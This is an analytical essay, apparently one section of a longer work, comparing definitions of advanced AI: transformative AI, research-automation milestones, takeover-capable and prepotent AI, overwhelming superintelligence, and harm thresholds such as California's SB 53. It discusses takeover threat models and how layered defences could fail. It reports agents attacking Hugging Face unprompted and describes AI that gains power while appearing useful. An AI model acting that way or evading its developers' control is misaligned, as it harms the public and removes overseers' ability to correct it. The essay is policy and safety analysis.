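The effect also depends on adoption. Firms have to buy the system and reorganise around it, regulators have to allow it, and it has to be cheap enough. Technologies like electricity often raise productivity only after a long delay, once people have invented many other things to go with them. AI could improve faster than it spreads. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives even odds that AI will take less than four years to go from expert level to beyond the top geniuses, a range he calls the superhuman gap. He expects the economy to take longer than that to absorb human-range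 AI, so superhuman AI arrives first in most of the futures he considers.

A catastrophe needs much less adoption than an economic boom does. One group with one copy of a pathogen-design model may be enough. A label that depends on wide use would therefore apply late to the systems for which timing matters most.

The best defence of "transformative AI" is that Karnofsky and Cotra wanted a target for forecasts, not a signal to act. A grant-maker needs to know roughly when AI might transform society, but doesn't need to settle whether the cause will be one program or many, or whether machines can have feelings. When Filan suggested to Cotra that the definition lacked concreteness, she agreed that this was a drawback and said her colleagues used more specific pictures when they discussed strategy.

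The forecasts affected decisions. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and Cotra's report supported the view that there was. She said that if the report had found no plausible route for 30 years or more, the organisation would have talked less about AI and cared more about slow investments, such as work with high school students. To forecast a date, she had to estimate when the computation needed to train a transformative model would become affordable, and her estimates of that computation spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

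I find no fault with the label for planning over decades.

 It is much less help to a company that has to decide this month whether to release a model.

### Tests of what a system gets done

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, used "artificial capable intelligence" for a stage between the chatbots of the time and AGI, when AI can pursue a complicated goal in the real world with little supervision. To test for it, he proposed giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The AI would have to study the market, find a product, negotiate with manufacturers and run the advertising. People would step in only for a few formalities, such as opening a bank account.

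Success would be good evidence of planning and persistence, which also matter for causing damage. But profit is a noisy measure, because a system could get lucky with one product or pass by cheating its customers. Profit also depends on competition. If a thousand copies of a system entered the same market, most would probably fail, even if any one of them could have succeeded alone. Failure would be weak evidence of safety, because a system that can't negotiate a contract may still be able to design a virus.

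Another approach grades AI by the length of the tasks it can do. In Richard Ngo's t-AGI framework, as described by AISafety.info, a "1-second AGI" can do most tasks that take a person one second, and a "1-month AGI" can do most tasks that take a month, such as developing a new app. METR has found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, can do tasks at least 16 hours long, but those tasks mainly involve software, so the result doesn't make the model a 16-hour AGI, which would have to do most tasks of that length.

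### Milestones in automating AI research

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky later focused on PASTA, AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. AI research is a small part of that work, but automating it could set off the intelligence explosion that Good described.

Cotra has since proposed, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, measuring how automated a field is by what would happen to its progress if all the people stopped working. AI reaches adequacy when it can make any progress at all by itself. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow the field more than losing all the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would speed up progress, as it would in chess, where a human partner can only make a computer play worse.

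Farming has not even reached adequacy, because tractors would produce nothing without people, although modern harvests would collapse without machines. The losses from removing people and from removing machines need not add up to 100%, because each makes the other more productive. In the invented figures below, people and AI together always make 100 units of progress.

| People alone | AI alone | Milestone |
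|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | None |
| 50 | 5 | Adequacy |
| 20 | 40 | Parity |
| 5 | 80 | Full automation, which Cotra defined as a slowdown of less than 25% without technical staff |
| 2 | 105 | Supremacy |

Cotra doubts that AI research has reached adequacy, but she would not be totally shocked to learn that it had. The milestone could pass unnoticed, since no company would hand its research to AI agents that could barely keep it going. She expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year.

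The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, divides the same process into more steps in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which defines five milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI must do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the entire coding staff of a company's AGI project, using 5% of its computing power |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Also match the best human researcher's "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them |
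| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the project's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and its median researcher |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | At least match the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The automated coder only has to match what the human coders could do without AI. In its first quarterly update of 2026, AI Futures Project put this another way, saying that the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI. This is Cotra's parity, applied to coding. The group's earlier milestone, the "superhuman coder", was far more demanding. According to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, a company with 100 research engineers would need to be able to run 3,000 agents, each 30 times as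 fast as its best engineer, which is equivalent to the output of 90,000 such engineers.

For the fourth milestone, the AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources. It needn't do them all at once. Superintelligence uses the same jobs but sets a higher standard of performance. AI Futures Project measures the gaps in standard deviations, so if *m* is the median professional and *b* is the best human, superintelligence begins at:

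s = b + 2 × (b − m)

Suppose the median professional is at 0 and the best human is 4 standard deviations higher, which on a bell curve is about one person in 32,000. The threshold is then 4 + 2 × 4 = 12. It usually rises with the size of the group, because the best member of a larger group is usually better. The threshold is about 9.3 if the best is one in a thousand (3.09 standard deviations) and about 14.3 if the best is one in a million (4.75). To limit this problem, the definition uses a hypothetical group in which everyone who took the SAT, an American college entrance test, had trained for the profession.

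This definition is more exact than Bostrom's "greatly exceeds", but nobody could check it directly. On a bell curve, about one person in 6 × 10³² would be 12 standard deviations above the median, so the definition relies on an imaginary, unlimited supply of people from parallel Earths. Forecasters can use it in a model that needs a formula to produce a date, but it is hard to imagine a court applying it.

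The early milestones are more practical, but they matter only if automated research leads to much more capable AI, and AI Futures Project is uncertain whether it will. The group modeled how long each successive doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take if only research taste improved. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each one takes 0.7 times as long as the last, any number of doublings would fit into 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months, until the AI neared some limit. If each takes 1.2 times as long, the fifth alone takes about 25 months. The group's median ratio in 2025 was 1.2, but the doublings got faster in 38% of its simulations. More computing power could also sustain progress. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years at 60%.

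### What OpenAI and Anthropic claim

AI companies have their own names for these stages. In 2025, The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI expected AI to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first target.

OpenAI uses "automated research intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The "automated AI researcher" that it wants by 2028 would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. OpenAI gives no test for the second category. People supervise the system in both descriptions, so the difference seems to be how much of the research it does between instructions.

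By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities.

Anthropic uses numbered automation levels. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. That share is work at the level it calls AL4, which people still supervise. The two companies' claims are hard to compare because OpenAI describes what a system can do and Anthropic describes how much of the work its system does, and a capable system may be given little work.

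Both companies also assessed their own progress. OpenAI set the target, defined what counted as an intern, judged that it had succeeded, and used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had completed their tasks. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. This doesn't make the claims false, and public benchmarks can't fully replace internal assessments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI went from reproducing about 20% of the papers in the CORE-Bench benchmark to saturating it in fifteen months, but that such tests can't show how much AI speeds up work inside a company.

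Outsiders have so far had little evidence to check. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. An earlier Anthropic report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) doubted the survey because people struggle to give well-calibrated answers. METR also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. A company that watches only for full automation could therefore miss the change it is worried about.

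### Why research milestones catch case E

The AI that excels only at AI research (E) is hard to place on a scale of general ability, because the scale gives no extra weight to the one skill that could improve all the others. Research milestones measure that skill. If E can also do its own coding, it is at least a superhuman AI researcher, even without any ability in law, medicine or persuasion.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold that fits E even better. AI agents cross it if, within about a year, they can improve themselves or other systems until the result could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They must be able to do this with less than 100 times the training compute of a leading developer, and with no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could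 give. A system can therefore cross the threshold because of what its successor could do, which a test of E's own destructive abilities would not measure.

The same paper has a lower threshold, at which a company would lose more by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. Clymer and colleagues call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", although companies' safety policies now contain research thresholds that require action. They also say that AI may never cross the higher threshold, because cheap and rapid self-improvement may be impossible. In that case, E would be very good at research but much less of a threat.

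### The other four cases

The AI that equals the median professional at all remote work (D) is almost exactly Cotra's virtual professional. Whether it transforms anything depends on how its owner uses it. The world has more than three billion workers, so a million extra professionals would not make the economy grow ten times faster. Cotra's forecast assumes that copies are cheap enough to use everywhere. But if the owner put all million copies to work on AI research, which Cotra says now has thousands of researchers, they might speed it up enormously. They could well replace a coding staff, though they would not be superhuman AI researchers because they would lack the best people's research taste.

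For the biological design model (C), "narrowly transformative" is the best label so far. Like nuclear weapons, C could permanently change one kind of warfare without changing most of the economy. No other label in this group fits C, because it can't do a remote job, run a shop or improve AI. But "narrowly transformative" doesn't by itself indicate danger, since a program that permanently changed how schools teach would get the same label.

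GPT-6 Astra (A) might also be narrowly transformative if its cyber capability permanently changes the balance between attackers and defenders, but it is too early to tell. OpenAI's account of its own research suggests that its agents are still well short of a superhuman AI researcher. Astra's Critical rating for cyber capability does not contradict this, because a model can be dangerous to computer networks and still need frequent help with experiments.

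The agents that attacked Hugging Face (B) were not doing work anyone had asked for. Because of the attack, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to train models and paused some training for two weeks, but these effects fall far short of an irreversible change to a sector of society. Measures of work could make such an episode look like progress, because an hour spent breaking into another company would add as much to a count of agent hours as an hour spent fixing a bug.

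## Labels for AI able to take control from people

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could still shut down the service it used to train models. Several labels are for AI that this kind of response would no longer stop. They depend on whether people could stop a system, not on which jobs it can do or how it compares with a professional.

Andrew Critch and David Krueger proposed an early one, "prepotent AI", in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). An AI system or technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

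- The transformation would be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse it, even if they all agreed that they should.

The first condition resembles Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Neither condition mentions intelligence or goals, so a fairly stupid machine could qualify if it copied itself faster than people could destroy it. Prepotent AI could also be good for people. Critch and Krueger call prepotent AI misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment, and any AI that humanity could not survive is automatically prepotent.

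This class leaves out some systems that could take control. An AI that quietly took over every government but left farms and cities mostly unchanged would arguably fail the first condition. The second condition assumes perfect agreement among people, which makes it very hard to meet. Real governments disagree and respond late, so an AI might be able to take control even if it couldn't defeat a united humanity.

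The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a different class when he examined the risk from AI that seeks power. His systems have three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world when someone does them at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
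- Agentic planning: they make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models are reasonably accurate about what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

Because the first property in Carlsmith's definition covers only "some set of tasks", jagged systems can qualify. An AI could be hopeless at medicine and still belong to the class if it were a superb military strategist. An AI with all three properties could sensibly plan to gain power, but it may have little chance of gaining much.

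An AI with these properties may also have no reason to try to take control. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, to have a reason it would have to care about the consequences of its actions for long enough that a takeover could succeed and the resulting power could be useful. An AI that only wants to deliver coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a plan that takes a year. Most of the labels below concern only what would happen if the AI did try, regardless of its motives.

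### Takeover-capable AI

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has used "takeover-capable AI" roughly for AI with more than a 25% chance of taking over if it were motivated to try and no other actor had powerful AI. A takeover would still count if the AI worked with others, for example by helping its developers seize power, partnering with a hostile government, or building a stronger AI that it controlled.

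Another participant in an online discussion objected that AI companies might already have such a system. If one leading company, or one rival of the United States, somehow knew that nobody else would ever have powerful AI, it could keep improving its models without competition and eventually gain a huge advantage over the rest of the world. A forecaster might well give it more than a 25% chance of taking over. Its present model would then count as takeover-capable, although nearly all the danger would come from the assumption about its rivals.

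The critic suggested fixing the definition by requiring a chance of more than 25% that the AI itself takes over. People could still help it, including people who wrongly believed it was helping them, but the original AI would have to end up holding the power. The critic thought this would clearly exclude the AI of the time. It would also exclude an obedient AI that a small group of people used to make themselves permanent rulers. That seems a serious omission, because everyone outside the group would have lost control just as completely.

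The critic preferred to drop the idea of takeover ability and instead define two moments: when it becomes catastrophic for an adversary to steal a model, and when it becomes catastrophic for a model to seek power without effective controls. To test for the first, a forecaster compares two futures. In one, AI developers immediately acquire security good enough to protect all their future models. In the other, they acquire the same security only after thieves have taken the current models. Theft is catastrophic if the chance of an AI-assisted takeover is significantly lower in the first future, for example at most half as high. Both futures include good security later because, without it, the loss of this month's model might seem unimportant only because thieves would take next month's too.

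The test for the second event has the same form. In one future, developers immediately become good enough at judging the risk of power-seeking that they never deploy a model that does more harm than good. In the other, they reach that level six months later.

Because the test uses a ratio, it is least sensitive when the chance of takeover is already high. If theft would raise that chance from 4% to 10%, the ratio is 2.5 and the theft counts as catastrophic. If theft would raise it from 40% to 60%, the ratio is 1.5 and the theft doesn't count, even though it adds 20 percentage points instead of 6. A limit on the percentage points added would avoid this.

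Greenblatt agreed that his own notion was problematic, but he found these alternatives even harder to reason about. He then offered a definition he liked better, in which AI is takeover-capable once plausible interventions on known human institutions, made within a few months, would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. AI could reach that point by becoming able to take over by itself, or by enabling a group of people to take over so quickly that they could resist any intervention.

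Under this definition, an AI running without permission inside OpenAI would not qualify if outsiders could defeat it by forcing the company to improve its security. The definition does cover human rulers with obedient AI, whom the critic's revision excluded.

The critic asked what plausible intervention could stop China from having a 25% chance of takeover if no other country could build powerful AI. China could develop its own supply chains and put its data centres underground, so other countries might delay it for years but not stop it. Greenblatt replied that he wanted to count a delay as success. He was trying to describe the point when even aggressive intervention by many parties might come too late.

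That point is useful for a government to know about, because before it, a warning that an AI is dangerous can still change the outcome. But the definition uses the word "plausible" twice, and its deadline makes the result depend on how fast governments act. Few legislatures could pass a complicated law in three months, whereas a minister with emergency powers might close a data centre in a day. The same AI could therefore be takeover-capable in a country that needs a new law but not in one that already has those powers.

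### One model in two worlds

Suppose a model could take over only if three defences all failed: the developer's security, outside monitoring of the model's actions, and governments' emergency response. The table gives an invented probability that each defence would fail against a determined attempt by this model.

| Defence | Chance of failure in a poorly defended world | Chance of failure in a well defended world |
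|---|---|---|
| Developer's security | 80% | 40% |
| Outside monitoring | 70% | 30% |
| Emergency response | 70% | 30% |
| All three, if they fail independently | 39% | 3.6% |

With a threshold of 25%, the same model is takeover-capable in the first world and far below the threshold in the second.

Assuming that the defences fail independently is optimistic, however, because one weakness, such as officials who trust the same AI for advice, could undermine all three at once. If their failures overlapped as much as these figures allow, the chance of takeover in the well defended world would be 30%, the smallest figure in its column, which is above the threshold. A regulator who looked at each defence separately could therefore approve a model that was takeover-capable.

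If a regulator adopted this label, its approval of a model would have to lapse if the developer cut its security budget or a government closed its monitoring agency. Approval would also depend on where the model runs. If a developer published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone with enough computers could run it, including people with no security at all, and the first row of the table would be close to 100% everywhere.

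Developers also could not easily tell in advance whether a rule based on the label would apply to them, because they can measure their own model and their own security but not the readiness of foreign governments. A better rule would require every model to be tested against the same published set of assumed defences, and a separate body would report on whether the real defences were as good. Developers would then know what standard to meet, and the regulator would know when it could lower the risk by strengthening defences and when it had to restrict the model.

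### Overwhelming and moderate superintelligence

Raymond Arnold, who writes about AI safety, uses "overwhelming superintelligence" for the AI that worries him most, AI that is "overwhelmingly superhuman compared to humanity". He fears it because it could outthink humanity strategically and would drive any subtle difference between its aims and human aims to an extreme. He thinks that if anyone built it with aims outside a fairly narrow range, everyone would probably die.

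Arnold contrasts this with "careful moderate superintelligence", meaning many AI systems that are each somewhat smarter than people and carefully controlled by their operators. No single copy is a threat, but he worries about them because people would run a great many and give them freedom to act. They might eventually produce an overwhelming superintelligence. They might also gain more power without doing anything openly hostile, by staying very useful while steering events in their favour.

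Supporters of Arnold's term think people could survive building an AI smarter than any individual, at least for a while, if it was not smarter than humanity as a whole. They make an exception for an AI that is weaker than humanity but understands its situation and has the advantage of surprise, because it might manoeuvre to gain overwhelming power.

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, raised two objections. The first is that an AI doesn't have to be vastly smarter than humanity to overwhelm it, because the outcome also depends on how good people's countermeasures are. The label "overwhelmingly superintelligent" therefore attributes to the AI's mind something that depends partly on the world, as the example of the two worlds shows. Another participant similarly argued that an AI much less capable than humanity as a whole could win if humanity used only a fraction of its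 power against it.

Arnold considered this more of an advantage than a fault, because people need to avoid being overwhelmed by an unfriendly AI, and they can do that by building weaker AI or by making civilisation more robust. But he also said he had meant something closer to what Shlegeris calls "galaxy-brained superintelligence", AI so capable that controlling it is basically hopeless. Arnold thinks that to withstand such an AI, people would probably have to augment their own intelligence, or use weaker AI very carefully to oversee the security of the whole Earth.

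So even the term's inventor uses it with two meanings. It can refer to an AI that better defences would move out of the class, or to one so far ahead that no ordinary defence would make a difference. Shlegeris's advice to avoid the word "superintelligence" when referring to AI that poses a substantial risk of takeover seems right.

Shlegeris's second objection concerns AI that could build an overwhelming superintelligence but isn't one itself. Arnold had mentioned it only in brackets, as AI that might quickly bootstrap itself to that level. Shlegeris thinks people can't hope to control an overwhelming superintelligence once it is running, but may be able to control an AI that could build one. Their main task is then to stop that AI from building one in ways they don't approve of.

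Shlegeris thinks that merely superintelligent AI could very likely build galaxy-brained AI within months to years if it were given or stole the necessary resources. It is much less obvious to him that it could do so with extremely limited resources. If he is right, control over computing power is a real safeguard against the second kind, and a single label for both kinds would hide that. Arnold didn't dispute the distinction. He finds both kinds worrying, the second somewhat less so.

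Another participant questioned whether each copy of a moderate superintelligence is harmless. An "instance" could mean one line of reasoning, one program, or everything that belongs to one owner. Whether the copies are harmless depends on how well they can coordinate. Unless people are confident that the copies can't or won't coordinate, the cautious approach is to compare all machine intelligence together with all the human intelligence that people can effectively coordinate. On that comparison, careful moderate superintelligence could become overwhelming superintelligence without any single copy getting smarter.

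### Independence and usurpation

"Independence-gaining artificial general intelligence", from the same discussion, means an AI program intelligent enough to become independent of people, for example by creating a computer that can copy itself and obtain its own energy and materials. The person who uses the term considers it more exact than "human-level AI", since a 1950s computer was superhuman at arithmetic but useless at chess.

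How intelligent such a program must be depends on its surroundings. With the technology of the 1800s, it might have to mine coal and build a steam engine to drive a mechanical computer, then work its way up to faster machines. On the Moon, it would have to make solar panels and chips from the lunar crust. A program that already controlled a factory could be less intelligent. A change in surroundings alone can therefore move a system into or out of this class, which is also a difficulty with takeover-capable AI.

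Independence is also different from control over people. An AI that settled on the Moon and never contacted Earth would have gained its independence without taking anything from anyone. An AI could also rule through human officials while depending on human power stations for decades. The inventor of the term "independence-gaining AI" likes that it doesn't imply hostility, so one can speak of an "ethical" independence-gaining AI without contradiction. The term is therefore useful for describing an ability but poorly suited to a list of threats.

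Seth Herd, another writer on AI safety, looked for a new word because "AGI" had come to cover both language models and something much more like a new species. He thinks some people put the risk of an existential catastrophe below 1% and others above 99% partly because they are imagining different machines. He contrasts a dangerous tool such as a nuclear weapon, which goes off only if a person decides to use it or makes a mistake, with a tiger, which wants to eat you and can work out how to get past your defences.

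The AI Herd has in mind can think about any topic, which requires more than a simple language model. It must direct its own learning after training. It can form beliefs about itself and its goals, so it has to keep behaving well after reflecting on them. It can also act, or its developers could easily enable it to. Herd expects developers to add these abilities soon after they build more limited AI, because the abilities are useful and fairly easy to add.

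He collected candidate names and found a fault in nearly all of them. "Parahuman AGI" was too vague. "Sapient AI" suggested a likeness to *Homo sapiens*, but he came to find it vague too. "Sentient AI" suggests feeling, but he meant understanding. "Artificial individuals" gave the right impression, but its abbreviation is "AI". He settled on "superhuman entities", which conveys agency but not the learning and reflection he set out to capture. It also brings back the comparison with people that makes "AGI" so hard to define. One reader suggested that people just list a given AI's features. The reply was that spelling them out each time is the opposite of having a shared vocabulary.

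In *Better concepts for a better debate about the future of AI* (2023), the futurist David Wood proposes replacing "AGI" and "artificial superintelligence" with three other terms. The one about control is "potentially humanity-usurping AI", meaning AI powerful enough to evade human attempts to constrain it and to take charge of the planet's future, with little regard for humanity's former position. He treats it as a special case of potentially catastrophic AI, which also includes systems that do damage through human malice or error.

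Wood defines his terms by actual or possible consequences so that people can set aside whether an AI "truly understands" or has real emotions. This works well for those two questions, but his definition includes the AI's lack of regard for humanity as well as its power. If the lack of regard is essential, a tester would have to know the AI's goals, and an equally powerful AI with benevolent goals would fall outside the class. If the AI only has to be *able* to act without regard for humanity, the class is almost the same as takeover-capable AI.

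His third term is for AI that transforms science, engineering and medicine, for instance by providing reliable treatments for dementia or cheap power from nuclear fusion. He hopes people can have such AI without it being fully general or having goals of its own.

### A clunky name or the familiar word

Arnold's proposal started an argument about whether anyone should invent such names at all. He argued that most of the AI people now want to discuss is kind of general, kind of superintelligent and kind of aligned, so they will stretch short, familiar words to cover it. In his view, anyone who wants to keep a concept exact should give it a name too clunky for casual conversation, or they will have to correct other people's usage forever.

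He also thinks people who coin terms should avoid words that others will predictably misunderstand. His example is "meta-honesty", which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defined as both being at least as honest as a highly honest person and always being honest about when one would be honest. Most people who hear the word will assume it means only the second part.

One critic questioned giving up on the word "superintelligence" so quickly, since Bostrom's definition is well established. Until very recently, this critic had not seen people use the word for AI that beats most humans at some tasks, a standard that the chess computer Deep Blue would meet, and perhaps a pocket calculator. Another critic welcomed finer distinctions and was happy to add a catchy word such as "hyperintelligence", but objected to choosing words to stay ahead of hype and quarrels on social media. This critic argued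 that people who want to think clearly should not abandon a good term at the first sign that others are misusing it.

A third participant agreed that "superintelligence" has the right connotation, since Superman is in a different category from the strongest human, not just slightly stronger. But "super" can also mean merely better, and marketers had begun to exploit that, so this participant favoured a separate term and proposed "takeover-capable AI". That name doesn't imply that an AI needs a different category of intelligence to take over. Individual humans have repeatedly conquered large parts of the world while being smarter than those around them only in limited ways.

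Arnold replied to the complaint about social media that specialists would have the problem too. If most people who study AI end up studying weak superintelligences, a researcher who uses "superintelligence" only for the overwhelming kind will have to explain that usage in every conversation.

Arnold appears to have been right that people couldn't defend the old meaning of "superintelligence", since the US executive branch now applies a capitalised version of the word to all AI. But he doesn't follow his own advice very well, because his term, "overwhelming superintelligence", still contains that word. A reader who thinks every chatbot is a superintelligence may take an overwhelming superintelligence to be a very good chatbot. "Takeover-capable AI" avoids this confusion and at least indicates what the danger is.

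A clunky name does little harm in a statute, which would have to define its terms anyway, but a newspaper reader who doesn't know the phrase may stop reading. The critics are therefore right that a movement can't make all its public arguments in its own jargon, and Arnold is right about any setting where an exact boundary matters.

### The five cases and the loss of control

These labels can leave out systems that cause catastrophes, as the biological design model (C) shows most clearly. C can't plan, so it lacks two of Carlsmith's three properties, and it could never hold power itself. It would be prepotent only if it led to a disease that humanity could not survive or that changed the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. If it led to a disease that killed 50 million people before doctors contained it, C would not belong to any class in this group.

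GPT-6 Astra (A) can make and carry out plans, and its Critical rating for cyber capability is some evidence of advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense. These facts don't show it could take over. OpenAI can still restrict or withdraw the model, which counts against calling it takeover-capable under Greenblatt's second definition. OpenAI's control would be weaker evidence against that label if someone stole the weights.

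The agents that attacked Hugging Face (B) coordinated, so it is safest to judge them as a group. Together they broke into a company but did not take lasting control of any institution. They had not gained independence either, because OpenAI could turn off the computers they ran on.

The million professionals (D) would individually fail Carlsmith's first condition, and they aren't careful moderate superintelligences, because a median professional doesn't outperform the best humans at anything. Arnold's worry about large numbers still applies to them. Whether they could take control depends mostly on how well they coordinate. Walmart's employees, who number about two million, show no sign of trying to overthrow governments, but they have their own lives and loyalties, while a million copies of one program might all pursue the same aim. If a poorly defended world had given them control of its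 banks and ministries, they might be takeover-capable without being better than people at any job.

The AI researcher (E) belongs in Shlegeris's second category, AI that people may be able to control but that could build something they can't. Greenblatt's first definition includes takeover through a stronger successor only if the original AI controls that successor, and E might fail to do so, just as its own developers might fail to control E. Under his second definition, whether E is takeover-capable depends on how quickly it could build the successor. If E needed a year and a large data centre, a government could cut off its computing power in time and E would not be takeover-capable, but if it needed two weeks, the government would probably be too late.

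## Classing AI by the harm it makes possible

The labels based on control left out C, a biological design model that led to 50 million deaths, but a label based on harm should include it. The simplest such label is "potentially catastrophic AI", which Wood uses for AI "powerful enough to play a central role" in killing about 100 million people or more within a short time. But C would qualify only if its diseases could kill about twice as many people as they did.

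Wood's definition applies however the deaths come about. A terrorist might misuse the AI, or a well-meaning company might rush to release it without enough testing. He also includes AI that changes employment and social media so quickly that politicians make terrible decisions. This last case fits the definition less clearly, because historians could argue for decades about whether the AI or the politicians played the central role.

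### From 50 deaths to 100 million

California uses a similar word for something much smaller. SB 53, its 2025 law on the most capable models, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the text of the law, the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the harm counts only if the model does at least one of these things:

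- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Wood's cut-off is 100,000,000 / 50 = 2,000,000 times as high, a difference of 6.3 orders of magnitude (powers of ten).

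| Event or cut-off | Deaths | Orders of magnitude above SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's "catastrophic risk" | 50 | 0 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | About 3,000 | 1.8 |
| Influenza pandemic of 1918 | Perhaps 50 million | 6.0 |
| Wood's "potentially catastrophic AI" | 100 million | 6.3 |

The real gap is wider, since SB 53 also counts serious injuries. An earlier version of the bill set the cut-off at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but halving it to 50 lowered it by only 0.3 orders of magnitude. The law's two cut-offs are roughly consistent. If a life is worth $10 million, close to the figure US agencies use when they weigh the cost of safety rules, $1 billion is equivalent to 100 lives.

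SB 53 can use a low threshold because it mostly requires developers to publish and report information. The same threshold would be too low for stricter measures, since fifty people can die in one hotel fire and few governments would close an industry to prevent that. Wood's figure is too high. An AI that could cause a repeat of the 1918 pandemic might not meet it, though any sensible government would want to act long before an AI did.

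### Who directs it, how much it adds and how likely it is

A harm-based label has to specify how severe the harm is, how likely it is, who directs the system, and how much the system adds to what people could already do.

Wood's label applies regardless of who is in charge, but under SB 53, who is in charge matters for some types of harm. Suppose a gang steers a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, and 60 patients die. The clause on cyberattacks appears not to cover this, because people supervised the model throughout, but it would apply if the model had done the same thing unsupervised. The law may make this distinction because criminal law already covers the gang, but the harm is the same in both cases and the model needs much the same skills.

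Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available. Its size depends on which tools count as available. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. SB 53 excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data).

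How dangerous a new model appears depends on the baseline. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen with the tools of 2021, 4% with the AI models already on sale, and 5% with a new model. The new model makes success 5 times as likely as the 2021 tools did, but only 1.25 times as likely as its competitors do. If a regulator always compared new models with the latest ones, ten releases in a row could each raise the chance by a quarter, which might look harmless, but together multiply it by 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it gets harder to apply each year because fewer people remember how to work without AI and testers have to keep participants from using it.

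It also matters whom the model helps. The figures below are invented too.

| | Novices making a known weapon | Experts making a new weapon |
|---|---|---|
| People who try | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of success without AI | 0.1% | 5% |
| Chance of success with AI | 1% | 10% |
| Extra successes expected | 9 | 0.5 |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Extra deaths expected | 9,000 | 5 million |

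The novices' chance rises tenfold while the experts' only doubles, and the novices carry out more attacks. But nearly all the expected deaths come from the experts. This is a good reason to set separate thresholds for the two groups, as several companies do.

Definitions are most often vague about likelihood. The phrase "powerful enough to play a central role" specifies no probability, so an AI that could kill 100 million people only after a long run of unlikely events would arguably qualify. SB 53 requires a "foreseeable and material" risk but gives no number. Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons refers to additional expected harm, which weights each outcome's severity by its probability. By that measure, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100 million people is as bad as certainly killing 10,000. Many people would think the first is worse, because societies recover from the loss of 10,000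 people.

### Naming the dangerous skill

Another approach is to name AI systems by what they can do instead of giving them a general label. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, treat advanced AI as a national security problem and describe much of the danger this way. They warn that the spread of "capable AI hackers and virologists" would make it easier for terrorists and other rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. They reserve "superintelligence" for something far broader, and an AI could be a capable hacker or virologist before reaching that level.

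A named skill is more useful than "AGI" mainly because it makes it easier to see what to do. An official who hears that AI virologists are two years away can look at the companies that make DNA to order, but would have no obvious next step if the forecast were about AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues hold up these companies as an example because they screen orders for known pathogens. The appropriate response also depends on who would use the skill. Hendrycks and colleagues would guard against terrorists by tracking AI chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into the models. They rely more on deterrence for rival states, with each side threatening to sabotage any project that would let the other dominate.

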